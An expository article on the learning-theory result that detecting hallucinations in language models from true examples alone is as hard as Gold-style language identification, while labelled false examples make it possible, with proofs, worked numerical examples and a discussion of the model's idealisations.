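# Impossibility and possibility results for automated hallucination detection

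## Learning a language from examples

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Several groups have built programs meant to detect them. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) formalized the detection problem and proved that a program that has seen only true statements usually cannot learn to tell whether a language model produces false ones. It can learn to do so if someone also supplies false statements labelled as false. Their proof rests on the problem of how to identify a language from examples of its sentences, which the theorist E. Mark Gold posed in the 1960s.

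### The setting

The *domain* is the set of all possible statements. Each statement is a finite string of symbols, so the domain is infinite but countable, meaning that one can list its members so that each appears at some finite position. A *language* is any subset of the domain. Gold used such a subset to represent the grammatical sentences of a natural language, while Karbasi and colleagues use it to represent all the statements that are true in one possible world. The mathematics is the same under both interpretations, and in most of the examples below the strings are numbers.

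The learner knows a *collection*, a countable list L₁, L₂, L₃, … of candidate languages. One of them is the true language, called the *target language* K, but the learner doesn't know which. It can also make *membership queries*, in which it picks a string and a candidate and gets a correct answer about whether the string belongs to that candidate. Each query is about a candidate, not about K as such, so no answer reveals which candidate is K.

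The evidence about K comes as a stream. An *enumeration* of K is an endless stream of members of K in which every member appears at least once, in any order and with any number of repeats. Each item is a *positive example*. The stream 2, 4, 6, … is an enumeration of the even numbers but not of the natural numbers, because it contains no odd numbers. If K is finite, some members must repeat. A *labelled enumeration* lists every string in the domain and marks each as inside or outside K, so it also includes *negative examples*, the strings outside K.

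### Gold's game

Gold (1967), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, described learning as a game between a learner and an adversary. The adversary secretly picks K from the collection and an enumeration of K. At each step it shows the next string, and the learner names a candidate. The learner may change its guess any number of times but is never told whether a guess was right.

Shafer's lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021) include an example with sets of numbers. The teacher shows 6, and the learner guesses the set {6}. After seeing 18, the learner guesses the multiples of 6, and it keeps that guess after 60. The next number, 14, is not a multiple of 6, so the learner switches to the even numbers. It keeps that guess after 1,002, and if the guess is correct, no later number will contradict it.

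The learner *identifies K in the limit* if, after some finite step, its guess never changes and names K. A collection is *identifiable in the limit* if a single learner does this for every K in the collection and every enumeration of K. This step may come much later for some enumerations than for others, and the learner need not know when it has come.

This standard is lenient about time. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, shows how little could be learned under a fixed deadline. If two candidate languages share at least one string and the learner must guess correctly by step n, the adversary can fill the first n steps with shared strings, look at the guess, and continue with strings from whichever language the learner did not name.

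The standard for streams, however, is strict, because the learner has to succeed on every enumeration, however contrived. Johnson thinks this makes the model a poor guide to how children learn to speak, because the streams on which a learner fails may never occur in a normal childhood. The same doubt applies to any use of the model for software. What happens when examples arrive at random is a separate question.

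Identifiability is a property of a collection of languages, not of a single language. If the collection holds just one language, a learner that always names it succeeds, however complicated the language is. Johnson found that several well-known writers on language acquisition had missed this and blamed the difficulty on the intricate structure of sentences, when it comes from how the candidate languages are nested.

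### Why true examples are not enough

Gold's negative result holds even for a very simple collection. Let Sₙ be the initial segment {1, 2, …, n}, and let the collection contain every Sₙ together with the set ℕ of all natural numbers. No learner succeeds on this collection, although without ℕ a learner could succeed by guessing the segment that ends at the largest number seen so far.

Fix any learner at all. The adversary builds its stream in phases.

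1. It shows 1 over and over until the learner guesses S₁.
2. It shows 2 over and over until the learner guesses S₂.
3. It goes on in this way, showing n over and over in phase n until the learner guesses Sₙ, and then moving on to n + 1.

Suppose some phase, say phase 5, never ends. The stream then contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, each finitely many times, followed by 5 forever. This is a legal enumeration of S₅, but the learner never guesses S₅ from the start of phase 5 onward, so it fails to identify S₅.

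Suppose instead that every phase ends. Then every natural number appears in the stream, so the stream is a valid enumeration of ℕ. But the learner guesses S₁, later S₂, later S₃, and so on forever, so it never settles on a guess and fails to identify ℕ. Every learner must fail in one of these two ways.

The adversary can wait for particular guesses without cheating, because a learner is a fixed rule that turns each finite sequence of examples into a guess. Anyone who knows the rule can work out in advance a stream that makes the learner fail. Johnson, who gives a closely related argument, also explains that watching the learner is a metaphor and that the proof requires only that a bad stream exists.

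A learner that always guesses the segment up to the largest number seen so far identifies every Sₙ, but it keeps changing its guess forever if the language is ℕ. A learner that always guesses ℕ is wrong about every segment. A third learner could guess ℕ while new numbers keep arriving and switch to the segment up to the largest number seen after 1,000 steps without a new one. This learner identifies every segment, and on the stream 1, 2, 3, … it also identifies ℕ. But the adversary can show each number a few thousand times before going on to the next, and the learner then alternates forever between ℕ and longer and longer segments.

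Johnson lists this sort of bias among those that cannot make a failing learner succeed. The compromise treats the absence of a string as evidence that the string is not in the language. People often reason this way, and Shafer's example is a colleague who never orders the salad. In Gold's game, the adversary decides how long to withhold any string, so its absence so far proves nothing. Shafer concludes that a model in which absence counts as evidence needs probability.

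The proof does not depend on numbers. Johnson proves the result for any collection that contains an infinite chain of languages, each strictly containing the one before, together with the union of the chain. Gold's theorem covers every collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. Such a collection always includes such a chain, because adding the strings of the infinite language one at a time produces a chain of finite languages whose union is the infinite language.

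This failure is called over-generalisation. If the learner guesses a language that leaves out part of K, some later example will fall outside the guess and show that it is wrong. But if the guess contains all of K plus other strings, every later example will fit the guess. Similarly, if K is the set of true statements, a learner that accepts all of them and some false ones will never see an example that corrects it.

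### What labels change

With a labelled enumeration, by contrast, every countable collection is identifiable in the limit, as Gold also showed. At each step, the learner guesses the first candidate in the list that agrees with all the labels so far.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the short proof. Let Lₘ be the first entry in the list that equals K. Each earlier candidate differs from K, so some string belongs to one of the two languages but not the other. The stream covers the whole domain, so it reaches that string after finitely many steps, and the string's label permanently rules the candidate out. Only m − 1 candidates come before Lₘ, so all of them are ruled out after finitely many steps. Lₘ never conflicts with a label, so the learner guesses it from then on.

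The labels matter when the string that distinguishes the candidate from K is in the candidate but outside K, because a stream of positive examples would never include it. In the segments example, if the list is ℕ, S₁, S₂, S₃, … and the target is S₅, the learner guesses ℕ until a number above 5 arrives labeled "outside". It settles on S₅ once it has seen 5 labeled "inside" and any larger number labeled "outside". If the target is ℕ, the learner's first guess is right, but it can never confirm this from the labels.

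The theorem covers "every countable collection" only if the learner can get its membership queries answered, since the method above makes such queries at every step. Gold required learners to be computable, and according to Johnson's appendix, computable learners cannot identify the collection of all recursive languages (those for which some program can decide membership), even from labelled examples. That collection is countable, but this does not contradict the theorem, because no single program can list all those languages and answer membership queries about every one.

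### Angluin's condition

Which collections can a learner identify from positive examples alone? Dana Angluin settled this in 1980. Her central notion is the *tell-tale*, a finite part of a language that no smaller candidate contains. Exactly stated, a collection L₁, L₂, L₃, … satisfies Angluin's condition if for every i there is a finite set Tᵢ ⊆ Lᵢ such that, for every j,

if Tᵢ ⊆ Lⱼ, then Lⱼ is not a proper subset of Lᵢ.

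She proved that a countable collection is identifiable in the limit from positive examples if and only if it satisfies this condition, subject to a proviso about computation discussed below.

A tell-tale Tᵢ rules out only the candidates strictly contained in Lᵢ. If one of these is the true language, positive examples can never show that the guess Lᵢ is too general. Larger candidates, and candidates that only partly overlap with Lᵢ, may also contain Tᵢ, so *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) is slightly too generous in describing a tell-tale as a finite fingerprint of its language. In the collection of segments, {n} is a tell-tale for Sₙ, because every segment that contains n also contains everything below it. ℕ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers has a largest element n, and Sₙ contains the whole set but is smaller than ℕ.

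Shafer's proof that the condition is necessary uses an idea of Lenore and Manuel Blum, the locking sequence. Suppose a learner identifies every language in the collection, and let L be one of them. Then L must have a locking sequence, which is a finite sequence of members of L after which no further members of L, in any order, change the learner's guess. Otherwise, the adversary could take an enumeration of L and, after each item, insert finitely many more members of L that make the learner change its guess. On this new enumeration of L, the guess would never settle, which contradicts the assumption that the learner identifies L. The locked guess must be L, because the adversary can follow the locking sequence with a full enumeration of L.

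Now let T be the set of strings in the locking sequence. Suppose some candidate L′ contained T and were a proper subset of L. The adversary could show the locking sequence and then enumerate L′. The whole sequence enumerates L′, but all its strings are also in L, so the learner stays locked on L and never finds L′. Hence no such L′ exists, and T is a tell-tale for L.

To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose every candidate Lᵢ has a tell-tale Tᵢ, and the learner has a procedure that lists the members of Tᵢ when given i. At step n, the learner runs the procedure for n steps on each of the first n candidates. It then guesses the first of these candidates, Lₖ, that passes two checks: every member of Tₖ listed so far has appeared in the stream, and Lₖ contains every string in the stream so far. If no candidate passes, the learner guesses arbitrarily.

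Let Lₘ again be the first entry equal to K. The stream contains only strings from K and eventually includes all of Tₘ, so from some step onward Lₘ passes both checks. Every earlier candidate Lₖ eventually fails for good. If Tₖ contains a string outside K, that string never appears in the stream, so Lₖ fails from the point where the procedure has listed all of Tₖ. If Tₖ lies wholly inside K, then by the tell-tale property K is not a proper subset of Lₖ. K also differs from Lₖ, so it has a member that Lₖ lacks, and Lₖ fails permanently once that member appears. After finitely many steps, Lₘ is therefore the first candidate to pass, and it remains so.

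The proviso about a procedure that lists the tell-tales matters only for computable learners. A learner with no computational limits can have the tell-tales built in, so they only need to exist. A computable learner also needs access to them. According to the survey *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007), a program that lists each tell-tale is enough, even if it never signals that the list is complete. If tell-tales merely exist, some computable learner will still make only correct guesses from some step onward, but it may keep switching forever between different descriptions of the same language. The survey reports that for some collections, computable learners can do no better. Karbasi and colleagues place no computational restrictions on their learners, so their negative result depends on whether tell-tales exist.

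### Which collections pass

| Collection | Tell-tale | Identifiable from positive examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite collection | One member of the language missing from each smaller candidate | Yes |
| All finite languages | The language itself | Yes |
| The multiples of i, for each i | {i} | Yes |
| ℕ without one number, for each number | Any finite subset, since no candidate contains another | Yes |
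| Pattern languages | A finite set, as explained below | Yes |
| ℕ and all initial segments | None for ℕ | No |
| ℕ, and ℕ without one number for each number | None for ℕ | No |
| Regular languages | None for any infinite language | No |
| Context-free languages | None for any infinite language | No |

Karbasi and colleagues use the multiples as their first example and state that detection is impossible for this collection, but their own theorem implies that it is possible. If the multiples of j include i, then j divides i, so the multiples of j include every multiple of i and cannot form a smaller language. A learner only has to guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. The error affects the example but not the theorems.

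A pattern is a string of fixed letters and variables, such as *axbx*. Its language contains every string made by replacing each variable with a non-empty string, using the same replacement wherever that variable recurs. Angluin showed that the pattern languages are identifiable. A pattern is never longer than the strings it produces, so only finitely many pattern languages contain any given string. Lange and colleagues call this property finite thickness. It ensures that each pattern language has a tell-tale, which can consist of one string from the language plus, for each of the finitely many smaller candidates containing that string, a string from the language that the candidate lacks. Lange and colleagues note that finite thickness is sufficient but not necessary for identifiability, since the class of finite languages is identifiable without it.

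A small change can make an identifiable collection unidentifiable. If variables may also stand for the empty string, the pattern languages are no longer identifiable over some alphabets, a result that took researchers many years to prove. The fourth collection in the table is identifiable, but adding the single language ℕ makes it unidentifiable. Any finite set of numbers leaves out some number i, so ℕ without i is a smaller language in the collection that still contains the set.

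The regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. They include every finite language, so if L is an infinite regular language and T is any finite part of it, T is itself a smaller candidate that contains T. L therefore has no tell-tale. It also has none among the context-free languages, a larger class that can describe nested structure such as matching brackets, or in any other class that contains the regular languages, because adding candidates to a collection cannot give L a tell-tale.

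Kalavasis and colleagues write in their paper on characterizations that identification is hard for essentially all infinite collections. Taken literally, this is too strong, since several infinite collections in the table can be identified, but it is a fair description of the classes people would choose if they wanted to leave the possibilities open. For example, a collection of possible worlds cannot be identified if it allows every finite set of statements to be the whole truth and also contains one world with infinitely many truths. Generation in the limit, in which an algorithm need not name K but only produce new members of it from some step onward, is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages, as Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024.

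## What it means to detect hallucinations in the limit

A learner that sees only true examples usually cannot identify a language, but it can always generate from it. A *detector* is a learner that sees true statements, can examine a language model, and has to work out whether the model ever produces a false statement. Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection is as hard as identification, in a paper posted in April 2025, revised in June and published at that year's Conference on Language Modeling. How much this theorem implies about real detectors depends on how it defines detection.

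### The definition

The paper represents a language model by its *output set* G, the set of all statements the model can produce. G can be any subset of the domain and need not be one of the candidate languages. A *hallucination* is a member of G outside the target language K, so the model hallucinates unless G ⊆ K.

Before the game starts, the adversary picks a target K from the collection, an enumeration w₁, w₂, w₃, … of K, and an output set G. At each step t, the detector

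1. sees the next true statement, wₜ;
2. asks finitely many questions of the form "Does x belong to G?" and gets correct answers;
3. outputs a verdict dₜ, which is 1 for "the model does not hallucinate" and 0 for "the model hallucinates".

It can also query the candidate languages, as in Gold's game. A detector *detects hallucinations in the limit* for a collection if, for every K in the collection, every G and every enumeration of K, there is a step t* such that for all t > t*,

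dₜ = 1 if G ⊆ K, and dₜ = 0 otherwise.

As in Gold's game, a single detector has to succeed whatever the adversary chooses, but t* may depend on those choices.

The detector can therefore inspect G directly but gets information about K only through the stream. If it could query K, it would have nothing to learn, because it could go through the domain string by string and look for one that is in G but not in K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) also rules out queries to K.

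Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the definition with a collection that contains, for each i, the set of multiples of i. If K is the set of even numbers, a model that outputs the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, but a model that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because 3 is odd. A detector for this collection can again guess that K is the set of multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. At step t, it checks whether any of the numbers 1 to t belongs to G but not to the guessed set.

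Suppose the stream begins 6, 18, 12, 30, 4. For the first four steps, the guess is the multiples of 6. If G is the multiples of 4, the detector finds nothing wrong until step 4, when it finds that 4 is in G but is not a multiple of 6 and wrongly reports a hallucination. At step 5, the number 4 appears in the stream, the guess changes to the even numbers, and every later verdict is correct. If G is instead the multiples of 3, the detector correctly reports a hallucination from step 3 onward. A detector may switch between right and wrong verdicts, provided it does so only finitely many times.

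### The idealisations

The game simplifies reality in many ways. If a simplification makes the detector's task easier, an impossibility result still holds without it, because a task that is impossible with help is also impossible without help. A possibility result may not hold, because the detector may have relied on the help. If a simplification makes the task harder, possibility results still hold without it, but impossibility results may not. Karbasi and colleagues defend most of their choices by arguing that these choices help the detector.

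In the model, every statement is either true or false in a given world. The paper acknowledges that some real statements are neither, and argues that a negative result under this simpler division strongly suggests that detection is even harder in practice. This argument is reasonable, but it is not a proof. If a statement is neither clearly true nor clearly false, someone must first decide which verdict on it would be correct.

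The training data contain no errors. Karbasi and colleagues wanted their negative result to reflect the difficulty of the task, not mistakes in the data. Clean data help the detector a great deal. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each language in the collection is ℕ with one number removed. A learner can identify these languages from clean examples. But if the stream may contain one wrong example, then 1, 2, 3, … is a legal stream for every language in the collection, since the missing number is the one mistake. No detector can work on this stream either, because a model whose only output is 5 hallucinates if K lacks 5 but not if K lacks 7, and the data are the same in both cases.

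The framework does not include prompts, but a chatbot's output depends on what the user typed, and the same sentence can be correct for one question and wrong for another. Karbasi and colleagues expect their negative results to carry over to models with prompts and leave the extension to future work. Their expectation is plausible, because a model without prompts is a special case of a model with them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan offer a template for the extension in their version of generation with prompts, where the adversary supplies the beginning of a string and the algorithm must continue it so that the whole string belongs to K.

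The detector has unlimited computing power and can take any finite number of steps to settle on an answer. The authors allow this because better hardware might remove a practical obstacle, so their theorem should not depend on one. This again strengthens the negative result, but it weakens a positive one, because a detector that succeeds in the limit may need more examples than anyone could collect.

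Karbasi and colleagues assume that the model and the truth stay the same throughout the game. They give no separate reason for this assumption, but it too helps the detector. In practice, developers replace models and facts change, so a verdict that settles after a billion examples may concern a model that nobody uses any more.

Free access to G is also an idealization. Someone with only a chat window can confirm that a model produces a statement by seeing it, but can't confirm that the model never will. Even what G is for a real model is unclear, because a model that samples from its full probability distribution gives almost every string some tiny chance of appearing. Unless someone sets a probability threshold, G is nearly the whole domain, and the model automatically counts as hallucinating.

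An adversary chooses the order of the examples, which makes detection harder. Karbasi and colleagues acknowledge that this may look like a restriction, but they chose it to keep the exposition simple and write that their results carry over to examples drawn at random. Assuming an adversary strengthens a possibility theorem such as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's but weakens an impossibility theorem, because nobody arranges real training data to defeat a detector. Li and colleagues, who use the same kind of stream, call it an idealisation.

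The detector also gets no feedback on its verdicts and sees no examples of false statements. According to Karbasi and colleagues, this matches pre-training, when a language model learns from a large body of text. But people who build detectors can go beyond pre-training, and an impossibility result that depends on having no feedback does not apply to detectors that receive feedback.

Finally, under the theorem, whether detection is possible depends on how many possible worlds the collection contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) points out that enough background knowledge can make an unsolvable learning problem solvable. For example, a detector that checks only sums can use a collection with a single language, because the rules of addition already determine which sums are correct. The impossibility result matters for subjects where far less is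 known in advance.

### Judging a model and judging a statement

Under this definition, the detector classifies the model as a whole. A model with one false statement in its output set gets the same verdict as a model that is nearly always wrong, and the detector does not have to identify which statement is false.

Practical detectors usually judge one answer at a time. SelfCheckGPT, a detector that Karbasi and colleagues discuss, samples several responses from a model and looks for disagreement among them, on the theory that a model tends to state facts consistently and vary what it makes up. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task at the SemEval-2025 competition in which systems had to mark where hallucinations occur in a text.

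Researchers score such detectors on a finite set of test answers, and the result depends on the measure they use. Many evaluations use ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues found that several established methods performed up to 45.9% worse under measures closer to human judgement. The theoretical definition does not use scores. It requires a detector to settle on the right verdict for every model, so a detector that is right about 99% of models fails.

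The definition also doesn't account for how often a model is wrong. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) propose a graded measure for generators, the long-run fraction of steps at which the output is wrong. A generator that errs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes about √t mistakes in t steps, so its rate falls to zero even though the mistakes never stop. If even one of those mistakes is a false statement, the generator's output set contains a hallucination, and the correct verdict in the detection game is that it hallucinates.

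A low error rate also does not guarantee that most of the output set is true, because the set records which strings a model can produce but not how often. Panigrahi and colleagues note that a generator can repeat its correct strings more often than its incorrect ones, and so have a low error rate even if a large share of its possible outputs are false. As an intermediate goal for future work, Karbasi and colleagues suggest a detector that only has to determine whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

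### A rule for finite output sets

Judging a single statement x is a special case of judging a model, where the model's output set is {x}. A detector can always succeed in this case from true examples alone, whatever the collection, by answering "false" until x appears in the stream and "true" from then on.

If x is true, it belongs to K, so it appears at some finite step, and every verdict from that step onward is correct. If x is false, it never appears, so every verdict is correct. The detector doesn't need any information about the collection.

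The rule extends to any finite output set. Given a list of the model's outputs, the detector answers "hallucinates" until every one has appeared. If all the outputs are true, the verdict is correct from the step at which the last of them first appears. If any output is false, it never appears, so the verdict is correct throughout.

A detector with no such list can build one by querying G. It numbers the strings of the domain x₁, x₂, x₃, …, and at step t it checks which of the first t belong to G. It answers "hallucinates" if any of these members of G has not yet appeared in the stream. When G is finite, the detector finds every member after finitely many steps and from then on behaves as if it had the list, even though it may never be able to confirm that the list is complete.

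This can fail when G is infinite. Suppose G and K are both ℕ, so that the model never hallucinates, and the stream is 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, …. After step 1, 2 has appeared but 1 has not, so the detector outputs "hallucinates". After step 2, both have appeared, so it outputs "does not hallucinate". After step 3, 4 has appeared but 3 has not, so it outputs "hallucinates", and it continues to alternate forever. The look-up verdict on each number settles once that number appears, but there is no step by which all of these verdicts have settled, so the verdict on the model as a whole never settles.

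Checking the strings more slowly does not fix the rule, because the adversary can slow down even more. For some collections, a detector can do better by using its knowledge of the candidates. But this is impossible for any collection that a learner cannot identify, because hallucination detection is equivalent to identification.

### What the rule shows about the standard

The look-up rule satisfies the definition for each statement, but nobody would use it. A detector that follows it rejects the equation 17 × 23 = 391 until that equation appears in its data. After t steps, it accepts at most t statements, all of which anyone could find by searching the data, and rejects every other statement in an infinite domain, including all the true ones it hasn't seen.

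The look-up rule ignores the collection of candidate languages, and an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan shows how this can delay it. Suppose the collection has two languages, one with all strings and one with only the strings of even length, and let x be a string of odd length. Once any odd-length string has appeared, K must contain all strings, so a detector that uses the collection can accept x immediately. The look-up rule accepts x only after x itself has appeared. By Johnson's argument about fixed deadlines, even the better detector has no deadline, because the adversary can begin with as many even-length strings as it likes.

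Stricter standards would limit such delays. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes two for generation. Under the first, the step at which the last error occurs must not depend on the enumeration, and under the second, it must not depend on the target language either. By Johnson's argument, no detector could meet a single deadline for both languages in the example.

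Philosophers have long objected to convergence in the limit for much the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Wesley Salmon's complaint that this aim is compatible with any behaviour in the short run. One reply is to add further aims, such as changing one's mind as rarely as possible, which can greatly restrict what a learner may guess early on. But this addition does not exclude the look-up rule. If x is true and first appears at step n, the rule makes n − 1 errors and changes its verdict once. If x is false, it makes no errors and never changes its verdict. The rule is useless because it rejects every true statement it has not yet seen, and counting changed verdicts does not measure that.

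Success in the limit is therefore weak evidence that a detector would be useful. Failure is more informative, because it means that on at least one stream even unlimited time and computing power would not be enough.

### Comparing the quantifiers

The difference between finite and infinite output sets comes down to the order of "for every" and "there is". When the detector sees only true statements, G ⊆ K means:

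for every x in G, there is a step t at which wₜ = x.

If G is finite, there is a single step by which every x in G has appeared, namely the latest of their first appearances. If G is infinite, each x still appears by some step, but there may be no single step by which all of them have appeared.

Learning theorists call a hypothesis *verifiable* if some finite amount of evidence establishes it whenever it is true, and *refutable* if some finite amount of evidence rules it out whenever it is false (Stanford Encyclopedia). The hypothesis "x is true" is verifiable from positive examples, because the appearance of x establishes it. Finitely many verifiable hypotheses joined by "and" also form a verifiable hypothesis, because if all of them are true, the evidence will have established each one after some finite time. With infinitely many hypotheses, that time may never come.

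A theorem in the same entry states when a learner can settle a question in the limit. Each possible answer must be equivalent to a finite or countable list of refutable hypotheses joined by "or". "The model hallucinates" always has this form: x₁ is in G and never appears, or x₂ is in G and never appears, and so on. Each hypothesis is refutable because the string's appearance would rule it out. "The model does not hallucinate" has this form only for some collections, and tell-tales can provide it. If all of Lᵢ's tell-tale has appeared and no string outside Lᵢ ever does, then K must be Lᵢ, and a single string outside Lᵢ would refute that.

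With a labelled enumeration, the detector sees every string in the domain together with a label, and G ⊆ K means:

for every step t, if wₜ is in G, then its label is "true".

The inner "there is" has disappeared. If the model hallucinates, a member of G will arrive at some particular step with the label "false". This makes "The model does not hallucinate" refutable, like the encyclopedia's example "all ravens are black". An ornithologist who assumes that all ravens are black until one of another colour turns up will eventually have the right answer and keep it, although no number of black ravens makes it certain. A detector with labels can likewise assume that the model does not hallucinate until it receives an output labelled "false", and this works for every countable collection. With true examples alone, the assumption would be useless because no example could contradict it.

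## Why detection from true statements alone is as hard as identification

A detector without labels has only two things to go on: the true statements it has seen and its knowledge of the candidate languages. Karbasi and colleagues proved that these are enough to detect hallucinations exactly when they are enough to name the target language. Their theorem states:

a countable collection allows hallucination detection in the limit from true statements alone if and only if it is identifiable in the limit.

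Angluin's theorem then implies that a detector exists if and only if every language in the collection has a tell-tale. So a detector exists for the pattern languages, but not for the regular languages or for any collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

The proof has two halves. One converts a detection algorithm into an identification algorithm, and the other does the reverse. Neither conversion depends on how the original algorithm works internally.

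### From identification to detection

Suppose some learner identifies the collection. The detector runs this learner on the stream and treats its current guess as if it were K. Let x₁, x₂, x₃, … be a list of the whole domain. At step t, the detector

1. passes the new example to the learner and receives a guess L;
2. checks which of the strings x₁, …, xₜ belong to G and which belong to L;
3. answers "hallucinates" if any of these strings is in G but not in L, and "does not hallucinate" otherwise.

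From some step t* onward, the guess is K. If G ⊆ K, no string in G lies outside the guess, so every verdict from t* onward is correct. If G contains false statements, let xₘ be the first one in the list. The detector checks xₘ at every step from m onward, so every verdict is correct from step max(t*, m) onward.

The detector approves a model when it has found nothing wrong so far. It never checks all of an infinite output set, so it never establishes that the model is free of hallucinations. Once the guess is right, the detector can wrongly approve a model only until step m.

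Before t*, the detector may call a true output false if the guess leaves out part of K, and it may overlook a false output if the guess is too large. Lange and colleagues report that for some identifiable collections, every computable learner that succeeds must sometimes guess too large a language. A detector built on such a learner will at times approve a model that it later rejects.

Karbasi and colleagues call this transformation efficient. That is fair for the work at each step, which takes at most t queries about the model and t about the guess. But the number of steps before the verdicts are right has no upper limit, because t* can be arbitrarily large.

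### From detection to identification

The other half of the theorem transfers Gold's impossibility result to detectors. The proof constructs a learner from any detector that works for the collection.

A learner can always discard the candidates that lack some example in the stream. Sooner or later, this removes every candidate that misses a true statement. What remains is K and any candidates that strictly contain K, which no true statement will ever contradict. These are the candidates a detector can remove. If L strictly contains K, then a model with output set L would produce a false statement, and a working detector would eventually report it. The learner therefore tests each candidate as if it were a language model. At step t, it

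1. takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack an example seen so far;
2. runs a separate copy of the detector for each remaining candidate Lᵢ, with the same examples and with G = Lᵢ;
3. guesses the first candidate that the detector approves, or an arbitrary one if it approves none.

When the detector queries whether a string belongs to G, the learner answers with a membership query to Lᵢ, so no actual language model is involved.

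To see that this works, let Lₘ be the first entry in the list that equals K. Every earlier entry is a different language, so it either misses a member of K or strictly contains K. In the first case, the learner discards it for good when the missing member appears in the stream. In the second case, the detector eventually rejects it for good, because the stream enumerates K and the entry contains strings outside K. Lₘ is always consistent with the examples, and the detector eventually approves it for good, because a model with output set K does not hallucinate. Since there are only finitely many entries up to Lₘ, all of this has happened by some step, and from then on Lₘ is the first entry to pass. Later entries that strictly contain K do not affect the choice, even if the detector has not yet rejected them.

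Suppose Lᵢ is the set of multiples of i, K is the set of multiples of 6, and the stream begins 12, 6, 18, 24. L₅ lacks 12, so the learner never considers it. L₄ contains 12 but lacks 6, so the learner eliminates it by step 2. L₁, L₂ and L₃ contain every multiple of 6, so they never conflict with the stream. The detector has to reject them, which it can do because their smallest members, 1, 2 and 3, are not multiples of 6. Once it has, the learner guesses L₆.

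The construction needs the detector to be right only about candidates that contain all of K, because the learner discards every candidate that misses part of K whatever the detector reports. Detection is therefore as hard as identification even when the model can produce every true statement and the detector only has to determine whether it also produces false ones. Knowing in advance that the model's output set is one of the candidate languages doesn't help either. Detection is much easier when the output set is finite, since the look-up rule for that case needs no knowledge of the collection.

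Together, the two halves also turn a weaker kind of learner into a stronger one. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, distinguish a learner that settles on a single name for K from one whose guesses are all eventually correct but may alternate between different names for K. The second, weaker kind is enough to build a detector, because the detector uses each guess only to look up which strings belong to the guessed language. The learner built from that detector is of the stronger kind, because it always returns the first name that passes. This agrees with a theorem in the survey by Lange and colleagues, which states that the two kinds of learner succeed on the same collections as long as a program can decide which strings belong to each guessed language.

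### A model that produces every number

The theorem implies that no detector exists for a collection without tell-tales, but it doesn't show how a particular detector fails. A direct argument shows this for the collection containing ℕ and, for each number i, the set ℕ without i. Charikar and colleagues use the same collection over the integers to show how an adversary defeats a learner, and a small change to their argument shows how an adversary defeats a detector.

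The model under test produces every number, so G = ℕ, and the detector can be given this fact before the game begins. The model does not hallucinate if K is ℕ, but if K is missing a number, such as 5, the model hallucinates because it produces that number. The detector therefore has to determine whether any number is missing from K.

Fix any detector. The adversary proceeds in phases.

1. It withholds 1 and shows 2, 3, 4, … until the detector answers "hallucinates".
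2. It then shows 1, picks the smallest number not yet shown, and withholds that one instead. It shows the numbers above it that have not yet appeared, in increasing order, until the detector answers "hallucinates" again.
3. It repeats step 2 forever.

Suppose some phase never ends, and the adversary withholds 12 in that phase. Every other number appears, so the stream is a valid enumeration of ℕ without 12. The model hallucinates because it produces 12, but the detector never again answers "hallucinates", so it fails. If instead every phase ends, each withheld number appears at the start of the next phase. The stream is then a valid enumeration of ℕ, and the model does not hallucinate. But the detector answers "hallucinates" at the end of every phase, so it gives infinitely many wrong verdicts and fails in this case too.

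A reasonable detector for this collection might report a hallucination when the smallest unseen number has stayed the same for ten steps. If K is ℕ without i, the smallest unseen number eventually stays at i, so the detector settles on the right answer. If K is ℕ and the numbers arrive in order, the detector never raises a false alarm. Against the adversary, it receives 2 to 11 during the first ten steps and reports a hallucination at step 10. At step 11 the number 1 arrives, and the detector withdraws its report. The adversary then withholds 12 and shows 13 to 21, which causes a second false alarm at step 20. The false alarms continue every ten steps. If the detector waited for a thousand steps, or for longer and longer periods, the adversary would withhold each number for longer.

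Better access to the model would not help here, because the information the detector lacks is about K, not about what the model can produce. Karpowicz (2025) similarly argues in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* that because the facts are not inside the model, no internal signal can guarantee in every case that an answer is true. An internal signal in a real model may still be useful evidence if training has made it correlate with the truth. The theorem doesn't assume such a correlation or rule it out.

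The difficulty also depends on the collection including ℕ, the only candidate under which this model makes no errors. Every other candidate lacks some number, so without ℕ the verdict "hallucinates" would always be correct for this model.

Charikar and colleagues show that this collection becomes identifiable if the learner can make two guesses at each step. One guess is always ℕ, and the other is ℕ without the smallest number not yet seen. From some step onward, one of the two is right. More generally, they prove that a learner with k guesses succeeds exactly when the collection can be split into k collections that are each identifiable. Having two guesses does not help a detector here, because the first implies that the model does not hallucinate and the second implies that it does.

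### The multiples of i

A detector exists for the collection whose i-th language is the set of multiples of i, because {i} is a tell-tale for that language. Karbasi and colleagues state that no detector exists for this collection.

A simple detector guesses that K is the set of multiples of the smallest number seen so far. If K is the multiples of i, its smallest member is i, which appears at some finite step. From then on, the guess is right and never changes. Suppose K is the even numbers and the stream begins 6, 18, 12, 10, 4, 2. At step t, the detector checks the numbers 1 to t, and its verdicts on two models are as follows.

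| Step | Number shown | Smallest so far | Model produces the multiples of 4 | Model produces the multiples of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
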